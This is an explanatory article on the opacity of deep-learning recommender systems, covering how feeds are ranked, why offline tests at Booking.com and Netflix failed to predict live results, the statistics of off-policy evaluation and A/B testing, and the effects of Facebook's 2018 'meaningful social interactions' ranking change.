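# Opacity of deep-learning recommenders: why platform designers cannot fully predict what their systems do in deployment

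## How a deep-learning recommender is built and what its designers know about it

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for each user. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products, news articles or advertisements. Recommenders fill social media feeds, the homepages of YouTube and Netflix, and the suggestion boxes of online shops. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query, which matters most when the user could not have written one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) gives the example of news, since nobody can search for an event they have not heard of.

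Amazon launched the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s. It recommended products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social media platforms adopted the technique only in the 2010s (Narayanan 2023, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute). Around 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a short formula called EdgeRank. Engineers decided by hand how much weight to give a photo relative to a line of text and how to measure the closeness of two friends, and the formula ranked older posts lower. Anyone who had the formula and its inputs could work out why one post ranked above another. Machine learning then replaced EdgeRank, and the large platforms now rely on deep learning, which uses neural networks. These are layered mathematical functions whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from training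 on data.

A deep-learning recommender is opaque, meaning that a person cannot know the facts they would need to explain or predict its behaviour. A platform's engineers choose the objective (the quantity the system should maximise), the training data and the network's architecture, but training produces the rule that connects a given user with a given post. The engineers often find out what that rule does by measuring the recommender once it runs.

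### One feed request

When a user opens a social media app, the platform has about a second to turn everything it could show her into a short ordered list. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstruct the usual sequence of steps from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated classifiers first remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, and flag others for a lower ranking. This filtering is typically the same for all users, whereas every later step is personalized.

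Candidate retrieval then cuts the remaining pool, potentially millions of items, to about 500. On a feed built around followed accounts, the candidates are mostly posts those accounts have published since the user's last visit. On YouTube's homepage, almost any video could qualify, so a small model that needs little compute makes a rough selection. Retrieval only has to find plausible items, in any order.

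In the ranking stage, a larger neural network, the ranking model, estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. A formula combines these estimates into one score per candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Because the model scores each candidate separately, the top of the list can fill with near-duplicates, such as ten posts about the same political dispute. A final re-ranking step adjusts the order of the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page lowers the score of successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos may appear close together. A separate recommender inserts the advertisements.

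A post may not appear on a user's screen because a filter removed it, retrieval did not select it, the ranking model gave it a low score, or a diversity rule moved it down. The ranking model never scores most posts on the platform.

### From a history to a probability

To compare a user with a post, the system represents each as an embedding, a list of numbers that places a user or an item as a point in an abstract space, usually with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Narayanan explains an earlier, related technique with a simple example that also applies here. Each video gets two numbers, one for how funny it is and one for how informative, and each user gets two numbers for how much they like each quality. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a fair guess at whether the user will enjoy the video.

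Training a real system starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until they fit the record of who responded to what. Nobody supplies qualities such as "funny" or "informative". Some dimensions may come to behave like these qualities, but they are unlabeled, and many dimensions match nothing people have a word for.

In the simplest version, with a user vector $u$ and an item vector $v$ of $d$ numbers each, the calculation is

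$$z = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the second step squeezes any number $z$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. A deep-learning recommender puts neural networks around this core. In the "two towers" design, which nearly all large platforms use in some variant according to Chris Meserole in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, one network turns the user's attributes and history into a vector while a second does the same for the item. The split suits retrieval well, since the platform can compute the item vectors in advance and then look up the ones nearest to the user. A ranking model will often go further and feed user, item and context (time of day, device, what the user has just watched) through shared layers, with a separate output for each kind of response: a like, a reply, a share.

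The training examples are past impressions, each recording what the system showed, to whom, and what the person then did. The training procedure makes an enormous number of small adjustments to the parameters to bring the predicted probability closer to the actual outcome. The data record behaviour far more than stated preference. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of what they see, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

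Training produces a learned function that maps a user and an item to a prediction. This function is distinct from the code and the objective used to produce it, and it can be very large. Meserole puts the model behind Facebook's feed at 12 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That is too many for anyone to inspect one by one, although the comparison somewhat overstates the difference in complexity. Most parameters in recommenders of this type are usually in embedding tables, which have a row for each user, item or category, and a single prediction uses only a few rows.

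### The score, and how a small change reverses it

Engineers combine the predicted probabilities with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \times P(k \mid \text{user}, \text{post})$$

Here $k$ runs over the kinds of engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, and $w_k$ is the weight on each kind. Thorburn and colleagues find this structure in all the major news and social media recommenders for which public information exists. A weight can be negative, such as the weight on a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This". Weights can also differ widely. For example, X, formerly Twitter, has weighted a predicted reply far above a predicted like. Real formulas also include other terms, such as penalties for items that a filter has flagged.

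There are few weights, and the designers know them, but the same isn't true of the probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on these probabilities. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5. Post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a complaint about parking.

| Response | Weight | Post A | Post B on Monday | Post B on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
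| Like | 1 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Share | 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Score | | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

On Monday the photo ranks first. Overnight the platform retrains the model on fresh data, and the estimated chance that this user will reply to the complaint rises from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. The order flips at 2.2 per cent, so on Tuesday the complaint ranks first, although nobody has changed the scoring weights or the code. A large scoring weight amplifies any drift or error in the learned function. The same rise of 0.4 points in the chance of a like, which has a smaller weight, would have raised the score of the complaint (post B) only to 0.334 and left the order unchanged.

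To predict Tuesday's feed from the formula, a designer would have to know the network's output for this user and this post, and for several hundred other candidates, to within a fraction of a percentage point. She can get those numbers by running the model but not by inspecting it. Once the complaint leads the feed, more people see it, some reply, and their replies enter the next round of training data. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations change behaviour, which then shapes later recommendations.

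### Four kinds of knowledge

Whether designers understand their recommender is at least four separate questions, about the objective, the code, the learned function, and the behaviour of the system and its users together.

Designers know the system's objective because they chose it. But the objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, and they can know the proxy without knowing what it will reward. Until 2012, YouTube optimised for clicks. Uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and the company switched to watch time.

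Designers can read the code, at least in principle, but in practice it is spread over many teams. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations. One interviewee described business rules that keep political programmes out of certain recommendations. Different teams had written much the same rule in different ways for different recommenders, which the interviewee counted among the difficulties of the job.

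The learned function can reflect traits that no one included in its inputs. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, for instance by showing Black viewers an image of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it does not ask its users about race. Narayanan points out that both statements can be true. Viewing history is correlated with race, so a model that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something like the category, and an engineer would not discover this by checking the list of inputs.

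The combined behaviour of the system and its users is harder still to predict, even when every rule is explicit. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that a user would see it. Lowering that chance by 10 per cent made almost no difference to the post's reach, but lowering it by 20 per cent cut the reach tenfold. These figures are specific to the simulation, but such a threshold is typical when people pass things on, and nobody knows in advance where it lies on a live platform. Users, creators and designers also adapt to what they see happening, so the behaviour to be predicted keeps changing.

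### Two maps of opacity

In 2016, the social scientist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out. A company or state may keep a system secret. The person looking at it may lack the technical skill to read code. Or the opacity may come from the scale and form of machine learning itself, because optimisation over thousands of dimensions does not match the way people reason and assign meaning. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this difference "cognitive mismatch".

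The sources of opacity call for different remedies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses COMPAS as a clear example of secrecy. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its method is ordinary statistics, so a trained reviewer could assess it if the law forced the vendor to disclose it. A recommender's designers already have that access and the technical skill, so the only source of opacity left for them is the scale and form of machine learning, which disclosure does not reduce.

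The philosopher Kathleen Creel starts from that remainder. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) she sets aside secrecy and lack of training and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled builders and users. She separates three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that take an input to an output.
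- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data.

Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another. Programmers can implement the same algorithm in many different programs, so someone who knows the algorithm may not know the code. A single run may also go wrong for reasons that appear in neither the algorithm nor the code. *Contextual Trust* (2023) repeats Creel's example of cosmic rays that corrupt a detector, and adds that a copy of the input data can provide some run transparency without access to the machine. For a recommender, run transparency would mean a record of the candidates, model version and inputs that produced one user's feed at one moment.

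Machine learning complicates functional transparency, as Creel acknowledges in a footnote, because such a system contains two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Recommender engineers know the learning algorithm thoroughly because they picked it, often from a textbook, but they do not know the learned one. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the learning process as opaque too. On this view, knowing the training procedure does not explain how it arrived at this function rather than another.

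Both schemes concern only what a person knows about a computational system. An engineer with complete transparency in all of Creel's senses would still not know how several hundred million people will react to what a recommender shows them.

### Are recommenders black boxes to their builders?

Some of the people closest to the technology reject the phrase "black box". A former engineer who built music recommendations at a large technology company describes a system of fairly old and well-understood parts. Engineers craft the input signals by hand, a small neural network predicts several kinds of engagement, a formula devised by data scientists combines the predictions, and every adjustment goes through a large live experiment. In this account, the system is practically transparent to its makers compared with a large language model, even if it seems opaque to users. Narayanan makes a similar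 point about the public debate, writing that there is "a lot that is known" about these algorithms. He compares them with cars and smartphones, whose details may be proprietary but whose workings we understand. Thorburn and colleagues also think the algorithms need not be treated as mysterious.

Meserole calls large deep-learning recommenders "effectively impossible to comprehend and interpret". He argues that there is no reliable way to identify why a model of this size made a given recommendation, and that frequent retraining means last month's findings may no longer hold. Interviews with practitioners suggest that companies also accept some opacity by choice and benefit from some of it. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who work on recommenders for Chinese platforms that sell local services such as restaurant meals. One spoke of "deep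 black boxes" and said that replacing them with transparent models would mean "trading accuracy for transparency". Another said that full disclosure would help competitors.

Much of this disagreement arises because the engineer is talking about the inputs, the architecture, the formula and the test procedure, while Meserole is talking about the learned function. They still disagree about how well skilled staff can understand that function, and the answer probably varies with the system. A small network that uses hand-made features is easier for its builders to understand than a model with trillions of parameters, or than the transformer (the architecture behind large language models) that X has switched to, which doesn't use hand-made features.

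Builders do not always examine how their models work, even when tools for doing so exist. None of the nine news organisations in the study by Kareem and colleagues reported using explainability algorithms, which estimate which inputs drove a prediction. Engineers mostly debugged by hand, picking a few users and checking what the model recommended to them. At one organisation, the recommender linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue with an item about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors judged the pairing inappropriate. Another interviewee doubted that the team had any "method to entirely capture all things that could go wrong". News publishers have smaller teams and simpler systems than the big platforms, so this is weak evidence about Facebook or YouTube, but it suggests that even simpler systems can surprise their builders.

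The two sides hardly differ about effects. The former engineer excludes the social side effects of maximising engagement from the claim of transparency, calling them the one part that is hard to predict. Narayanan insists that the algorithms are simple to understand, but thinks that engineers have "very little" control over their effects. He sees no contradiction between these views, and there is none, because knowing how a system works is not enough to predict what it will do in the world. A traffic planner, for example, may know every road and junction in a city and still be surprised when a new road slows the traffic down.

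The testable claim is that designers can know a deep-learning recommender's objective, code and training procedure in full and still be unable to predict, before it runs with real users, what it will show them and what effects that will have. The records of Booking.com, Netflix, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter/X bear on this claim. It would be weaker where a careful designer should have foreseen the outcome from the objective, or where staff did foresee it and the company went ahead. It would also be weaker if tests on recorded data, done before any user was involved, predicted live results well.

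Platforms and outside researchers have a handful of ways to find out what a recommender does:

- In an A/B test the platform gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. This isolates the effect of the change, but most tests are too short to catch slow effects. They also assume that one user's behaviour does not affect another's, which fails for harms that reach everybody, such as damage to an election.
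- A holdback group consists of users whom the platform keeps on an older or simpler version for a long time. Long comparisons can reverse short ones: Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year.
- Sock puppets are automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them. Outsiders can run them without permission and control the viewing history exactly, though a script does not choose as a person would.
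- Donated or browser-collected data come from volunteers who hand over their histories or install software that logs what they see. The behaviour is real, but the volunteers may not resemble other users, and the log does not reveal what a different system would have shown them.
- A code audit examines the source code, and sometimes the trained parameters. It can expose the objective and the hand-written rules. For the learned function Meserole considers it of little use, and he advises policymakers to seek access for researchers to what the model actually recommends.

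## Booking.com and Netflix: better test scores that did not predict live results

Before users see a new ranking model, engineers test it on recorded data. They hide part of the record, often the most recent clicks, plays or bookings, and check how well the model predicts the hidden part from the rest. This offline evaluation costs little and exposes no user to a bad model. If a better offline score reliably meant a better result with users, designers could learn a great deal about a recommender before launch. Staff at Booking.com and Netflix have published accounts of better offline scores that did not predict live results.

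### Booking.com compares 23 pairs of models

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, drew lessons from about 150 models that the travel agency Booking.com had deployed to customers. Some recommended destinations or hotels. Others predicted whether a user was planning a family trip, summarised reviews, or set font sizes and background images. The company evaluated them with A/B tests on business metrics such as conversion (the share of visitors who book), cancellations and customer-service tickets.

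The authors compared models that had already succeeded in an A/B test with the newer models meant to replace them. For each pair, they recorded the relative gain in offline score and the relative gain in a business measure in a live test. For classifiers, the offline score was ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For models that order a list, it was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a booked hotel in fourth place counts as 0.25.

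There were 23 pairs, or 46 models. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the paper, most of the new models beat the old ones offline, but the correlation between offline gain and business gain was −0.1. Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance "just a health check". A correlation of 1 would mean the two gains rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. With so few pairs, the figure is imprecise. Fisher's transformation gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. A weak positive link is possible, but even at the top of that interval, offline gain would account for about 7 per cent of the variation in business gain.

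Every comparison started from a model that already worked, which probably lowers the correlation between offline scores and business value. The correlation would likely be higher across models ranging from useless to excellent. A blog summary that shares the paper's title, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), reports that all the families of models brought value at Booking.com and that machine-learning projects tended to earn more than other successful projects. Offline scores were a poor guide to the narrower question of whether the next refinement would add value.

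A better model may fail to improve live results simply because the product has no more value left to extract, or because the old and new models agree about most users. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper to practitioners, gives the example of an old model that is right 80 per cent of the time. The new model corrects half of the old errors but makes new ones in 5 per cent of cases, so the two differ for only about 15 per cent of users. Accuracy rises to 85 per cent, but most people see no change, and a live test may not detect the benefit to the rest. Booking.com's engineers therefore compare two models only on the cases where they disagree.

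Customers' reactions can also keep a more accurate model from increasing bookings. Very accurate predictions can unsettle people. One model learned to recommend hotels closely resembling the one a user was looking at, and users clicked on them, presumably to compare, but then booked less often. Accuracy scores also leave out speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service, an increase of about 30 per cent in latency reduced conversion by about 0.5 per cent, so a large model that predicts better but responds more slowly can lose more bookings than it gains.

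### Netflix and the stronger model

*Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, reports that Netflix's first attempts at deep learning disappointed its researchers even in offline tests. When the only input was the record of who had watched what, well-tuned simpler models did about as well. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes a similar start at Airbnb. The company's first live neural network used the same inputs as the older model and did not increase bookings, although later versions did.

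At Netflix, deep learning outperformed other methods once the team added more kinds of information, such as time. The usual method divides time into units such as days or weeks. A network given the raw timestamps of each past viewing and of the current request did more than 30 percentage points better on the offline ranking measure.

Some of Netflix's offline gains disappeared in A/B tests with members, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the one it was meant to beat. Steck and colleagues do not say how many times this happened, so their account cannot establish how common these failures were. They did, however, have access to the code, the data and the objective.

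The Netflix team thinks deep learning aggravates the problem. Netflix wants its members to be satisfied over the long term, but its models train on clicks and plays. These short-term signals may track satisfaction only within a certain range. A simple model fits the signals loosely and may never leave that range, whereas a powerful network can fit them closely enough to do so. The team also found that subtle changes in how it defined the training signal could produce large changes in the recommendations.

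A live model that uses timestamps always receives times later than any in its training data. The team did not know how far ahead such a model could extrapolate or how quickly its performance would deteriorate, so it retrains these models regularly.

The team responded by revising its measures along with its models. Over a series of live tests, it looked for offline metrics that better matched the online ones. It also introduced contextual bandits, algorithms that add some randomness to their recommendations and record how likely each choice was. The random choices show how members respond to videos the system would otherwise have left out. They may make some recommendations slightly worse in the short term, but careful design kept the initial decline too small to distinguish from noise in the tests.

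The team also added videos that members had found through search to the training data, since members search for videos that the homepage has not offered them. This method does not make the service worse for members, but it is hard to measure how much of the feedback loop it removes.

Unlike the news organisations that Kareem and colleagues interviewed, Netflix's researchers used explanation tools on their models and found them helpful. After all these changes, deep learning greatly improved both offline and online results.

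### What the recorded data leave out

Suppose a Netflix member would love a certain Korean drama, but the old recommender never showed it to her, so the log has no record of her playing it. A new model that ranks the drama first gets no credit for it offline, because the held-out data includes only what she watched, which was mostly what the old system showed her. A model that imitates the old system's choices will score better. Designers also can't tell from the log whether she disliked a drama or never noticed it. Offline evaluation therefore partly measures agreement with the old system, so designers need a live test to measure how people respond to the new one.

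More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the feedback loop mostly adds plays of videos the old system already favoured, leaving the neglected drama with no record in the log.

Even with a complete record, offline tests would still usually measure how accurately a model predicts an action, which is only a proxy for the bookings, renewals or profit that businesses want. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of the field, notes that public datasets often contain no price or profit data, and that it is often unclear how strongly accuracy correlates with commercial success. In Booking.com's example of near-identical hotels, accuracy and commercial success moved in opposite directions.

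A third cause would remain even with a perfect metric. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. The data and the objective do not determine which of these models results, so the outcome depends on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models can behave differently when conditions change.

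This could happen in a recommender for a city where the cheap hotels are all near the station. Suppose one model has learned that a certain traveller likes low prices, and another that he likes to stay near the station. Both make the same predictions on last year's bookings and earn the same score, so an engineer could not tell from the recorded data which model she had. If the station hotels then double their prices during a trade fair, the first model will recommend hotels in the suburbs, while the second will still recommend those near the station.

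D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing. They did not test recommenders, so applying the idea here is an inference. It is plausible because platforms retrain recommenders often, and prices, catalogues and tastes keep changing.

### Judging a new system from old logs

In principle, a statistical method called importance weighting can correct for the missing responses. It is the basic form of what Netflix's researchers call off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to show.

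Take a log of $n$ impressions. In impression $i$ the context was $x_i$ (the user, the device, the time), the system showed item $a_i$, and the platform recorded a response $r_i$, say 1 for a click and 0 for none. Write $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the old policy shows item $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the same probability under the new policy. The estimated average response under the new policy is

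$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Each recorded response is weighted by this fraction. If the new policy would show an item twice as often as the old one did, each response to that item counts double. If the new policy would never show the item, the response has a weight of zero. The estimate is correct on average across many possible logs, provided that the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one might show and that the platform knows those chances.

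The estimate is unreliable when the old system had only a small chance of showing an item. Suppose the old system showed an item at random, once in 1,000 impressions, and the new one would show it every time. The item's true click rate is 10 per cent. A log of 10,000 impressions will contain about ten showings of the item and, on average, one click. Each click has a weight of 1/0.001, or 1,000, so the estimated click rate is 1,000 times the number of clicks, divided by 10,000.

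| Clicks on the item in the log | Estimated click rate | Chance of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 30% or more | 8% |

These outcomes average out to the correct 10 per cent, but a platform has only one log. In nearly two cases out of three, its estimate will be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The platform would need about a million impressions to bring the typical error down to one point. A live test reaches the same precision by showing the item to 1,000 randomly chosen users.

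Evaluating whole lists is harder still, because the old system will rarely have shown the same list as the new one. If the two systems had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing at each of five positions, independently, the old system would have shown the new system's complete list once in 100,000 times. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but undervalues the rarely shown items that make the new system different. If the old system simply sorted by score, with no randomness, some items had zero probability of being shown, and weighting can't make up for the missing user responses to them. This is another reason to add some randomness to recommendations.

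Importance weighting also does not solve the proxy problem. It can estimate how many clicks a new policy would get, but if clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction, the estimate will be too.

### A filter before the live test

In an A/B test, the new system chooses the items and real people respond to them. The result therefore includes things an accuracy score omits, such as the effects of slow replies and customers' unease. Booking.com can separate some of these effects by adding a group for whom the model does not run, which shows how much the delay worsens the result.

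However, Wang, Gao and colleagues point out in *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*, a paper from Amazon, that a search engine can test only a small number of ranking models on users, so staff rely on offline scores to choose which ones to test. An episode of Recsperts, a podcast on recommender systems, describes a similar process in a discussion of Booking.com, where estimates from old logs are used for pre-selection and a correctly run A/B test gives the best estimate of the effect.

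How well that filter works depends on the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline metrics with advertising revenue across a series of models, giving each at least 5 per cent of live traffic and running no more than five test groups at once. The linear fit between the metrics and revenue was generally closer in pre-ranking, an intermediate stage that thins out the candidates, than in the earlier matching stage. Matching draws candidates from several parallel routes, and the paper recommends preserving the dominant ones to keep offline and online results consistent. This makes sense, since a better model on a minor route will barely change what users see. The paper rescales its revenue figures to protect commercial secrets, so the graphs show the fit but not the actual amounts.

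Booking.com's near-zero correlation is therefore not a general rule. An offline score should predict more when it measures something close to the business goal, as it can in advertising, and when the model under test largely determines what appears. The accounts by Bernardi and colleagues and Steck and colleagues also predate platforms' large generative recommenders, which produce a list of items much as a language model produces a sentence, so they do not show how well offline scores predict the live results of such systems. But the recorded data are still limited by what the old system displayed, whatever the new system's architecture.

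### What a short A/B test misses

Netflix's revenue depends on people staying for years, but a two-week test on a monthly subscription service covers at most one renewal per member. In *Challenges and Limitations in the Offline and Online Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, an abstract of a Netflix talk, Gomez-Uribe suggests that the ideal measures would describe how intensely and how often people use the service over the long term. Short tests have to use early signs instead, so the live experiment has the proxy problem too. Even a long-running holdback group cannot show how publishers would adapt if everyone had the new ranking.

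Novelty can also distort a short test, since people may click on a new kind of recommendation just because it is new. If it raises clicks by 6 per cent in the first week, 3 per cent in the second and nothing from the fourth week on, a two-week test will show an average gain of 4.5 per cent that disappears within a month. A short test can also underestimate a change that regular users come to prefer only after they get used to it.

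One user's booking can also limit what others can book. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* notes that standard tests of ranking algorithms assume no such spillover, but it can easily occur on a travel site. If the new ranking leads its users to book the last free room in a hotel, users of the old ranking can no longer book it. The new ranking then looks better partly because it has made the old one's results worse, and that part of its advantage will vanish once everyone has the new ranking.

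*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured how large such an error can be. The experiment tested a fee change on an accommodation marketplace, assigning it listing by listing in one part of the marketplace and by clusters of listings in another. When a single listing becomes more expensive, guests can move to a similar one in the comparison group, which widens the gap between the groups. Clustering reduces this problem by keeping close substitutes in the same group. The estimated effect on bookings was −0.207 when the change was assigned by listing and −0.142 when it was assigned by cluster. If the cluster figure is closer to the truth, the listing-by-listing test overstated the fall in bookings by nearly half. Some guests will still have moved between clusters, so the real error may be larger. The experiment dealt with fees, but rankings also shift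 demand between competing listings.

The groups can also affect each other through the training data. Suppose 5 per cent of users get a new model that recommends more obscure films, and both models retrain every night on all users' viewing. The old model learns from what the 5 per cent watch and starts to recommend some of the same films, so the measured difference shrinks. Meanwhile, 95 per cent of the new model's training data come from people using the old one. Engineers can train each model only on its own users' data, but then the new model has far less to learn from and may do worse for that reason alone. The 5 per cent test also does not reproduce the conditions after a full launch, when nearly all the new data come from people using the new model.

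## Facebook: the 2018 ranking change and the 2021 demotion failure

The A/B tests at Booking.com and Netflix measured how customers responded to a changed ranking. On a social network, the people who write the posts also respond to the ranking. Facebook encountered this problem after January 2018, when it gave a new objective to its News Feed, the personalised list of posts users see when they open the site.

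Until then, product managers had worked to help people find relevant content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told them to help people interact more with friends and family instead. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, announced that the ranking would also prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

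Most of what outsiders know about the 2018 ranking change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American authorities in 2021. Staff whose job was to find harm wrote many of the memos, so the critics' side is better documented than management's.

### The aim and the points

Zuckerberg cited research showing that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). He said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Training videos and memos also gave a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook chose its new objective partly to reverse this decline, although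 a data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined".

The designers turned "meaningful" into a number by giving points to each kind of response. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives the values from one internal document:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry, care) or plain reshare | 5 |
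| Comment, message in a group, or reply to a public event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report a slightly different version, in which any "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30 points. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

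*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) dates the weight on emoji reactions to 2017, before MSI. Facebook's engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and signalled a stronger emotional response. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

By early 2021, Facebook's models for meaningful interactions used neural networks that predict several responses at once (Facebook, 2021). Staff set the points for each type of response by hand, and the networks estimated how likely each user was to respond in each way.

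One post that did well under the new ranking was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Before multipliers, a comment earned 15 points, whether hostile or friendly, and a share earned 5, so the list's comments and shares came to 305,000 points, as many as 305,000 likes would earn.

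A Facebook researcher noted in 2019 that people who commented to complain about a post did not realise the system would count the complaint as meaningful engagement and show them more posts like it. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which had the same effect.

### What staff found after the launch

By the company's own measures, the change did much of what management wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent on Facebook had fallen, as predicted, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

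In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was spreading best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year. Facebook's data scientists still took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" in politics and news.

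In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed this to the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

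Other staff who studied the posts found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, and that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and health misinformation. In 2019, researchers ran three test accounts that engaged only with what Facebook recommended. Within days, the one posing as an American conservative was getting material about the QAnon conspiracy theory. This test shows that the recommendations can lead a user to such material, but it doesn't measure how many people that happens to, because few real users accept every suggestion.

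The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the attention paid to the angry emoji. It argued that "love" did far more to promote posts, because all the emoji had the same weight and people used "love" about 25 times as often. This is true across the whole platform. In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the loves were worth 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2 billion.

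Angry reactions were a tiny part of the total, but they could still determine which posts rose, because the ranking compares individual posts and the angry reactions were concentrated on bad ones. A misleading post with 100 likes and 60 angry reactions would earn 400 points, the same as a harmless post with 400 likes.

### Why a test on users could not show how posters would respond

Suppose a political party's calm posts and attack posts each reach 100,000 people under the old ranking, and the new ranking doubles the reach of attack posts. If Facebook tests the new ranking on 1 per cent of users, an attack post reaches 99,000 people through the old ranking and 2,000 through the new one. The party's staff will not notice the extra 1,000 people, but they will notice when an attack post reaches 200,000 after the full launch.

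A bigger test would not solve this. With half of all users on the new ranking, an attack would reach 150,000 people, and the party might well write more of them. But users on the old ranking follow the party too, so their feeds would also show more attacks, and the difference between the two groups would largely disappear.

To measure how posters responded to the 2018 ranking change, Facebook would have had to switch the ranking for whole countries and compare them. There were few countries to compare, and they differed in many other ways. Facebook could also ask political parties how they had responded, which its researchers did about 15 months after the launch.

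*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson uses this idea to reconcile the risk of serious harm with the mixed results of experiments on individual users, such as the finding that changes to Facebook feeds around the 2020 American election did not measurably shift several political attitudes. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further, arguing that the effect of audience feedback on people who produce content is "by far the largest effect". Neither claim is a measurement, but the internal reports from Poland and Spain describe this process.

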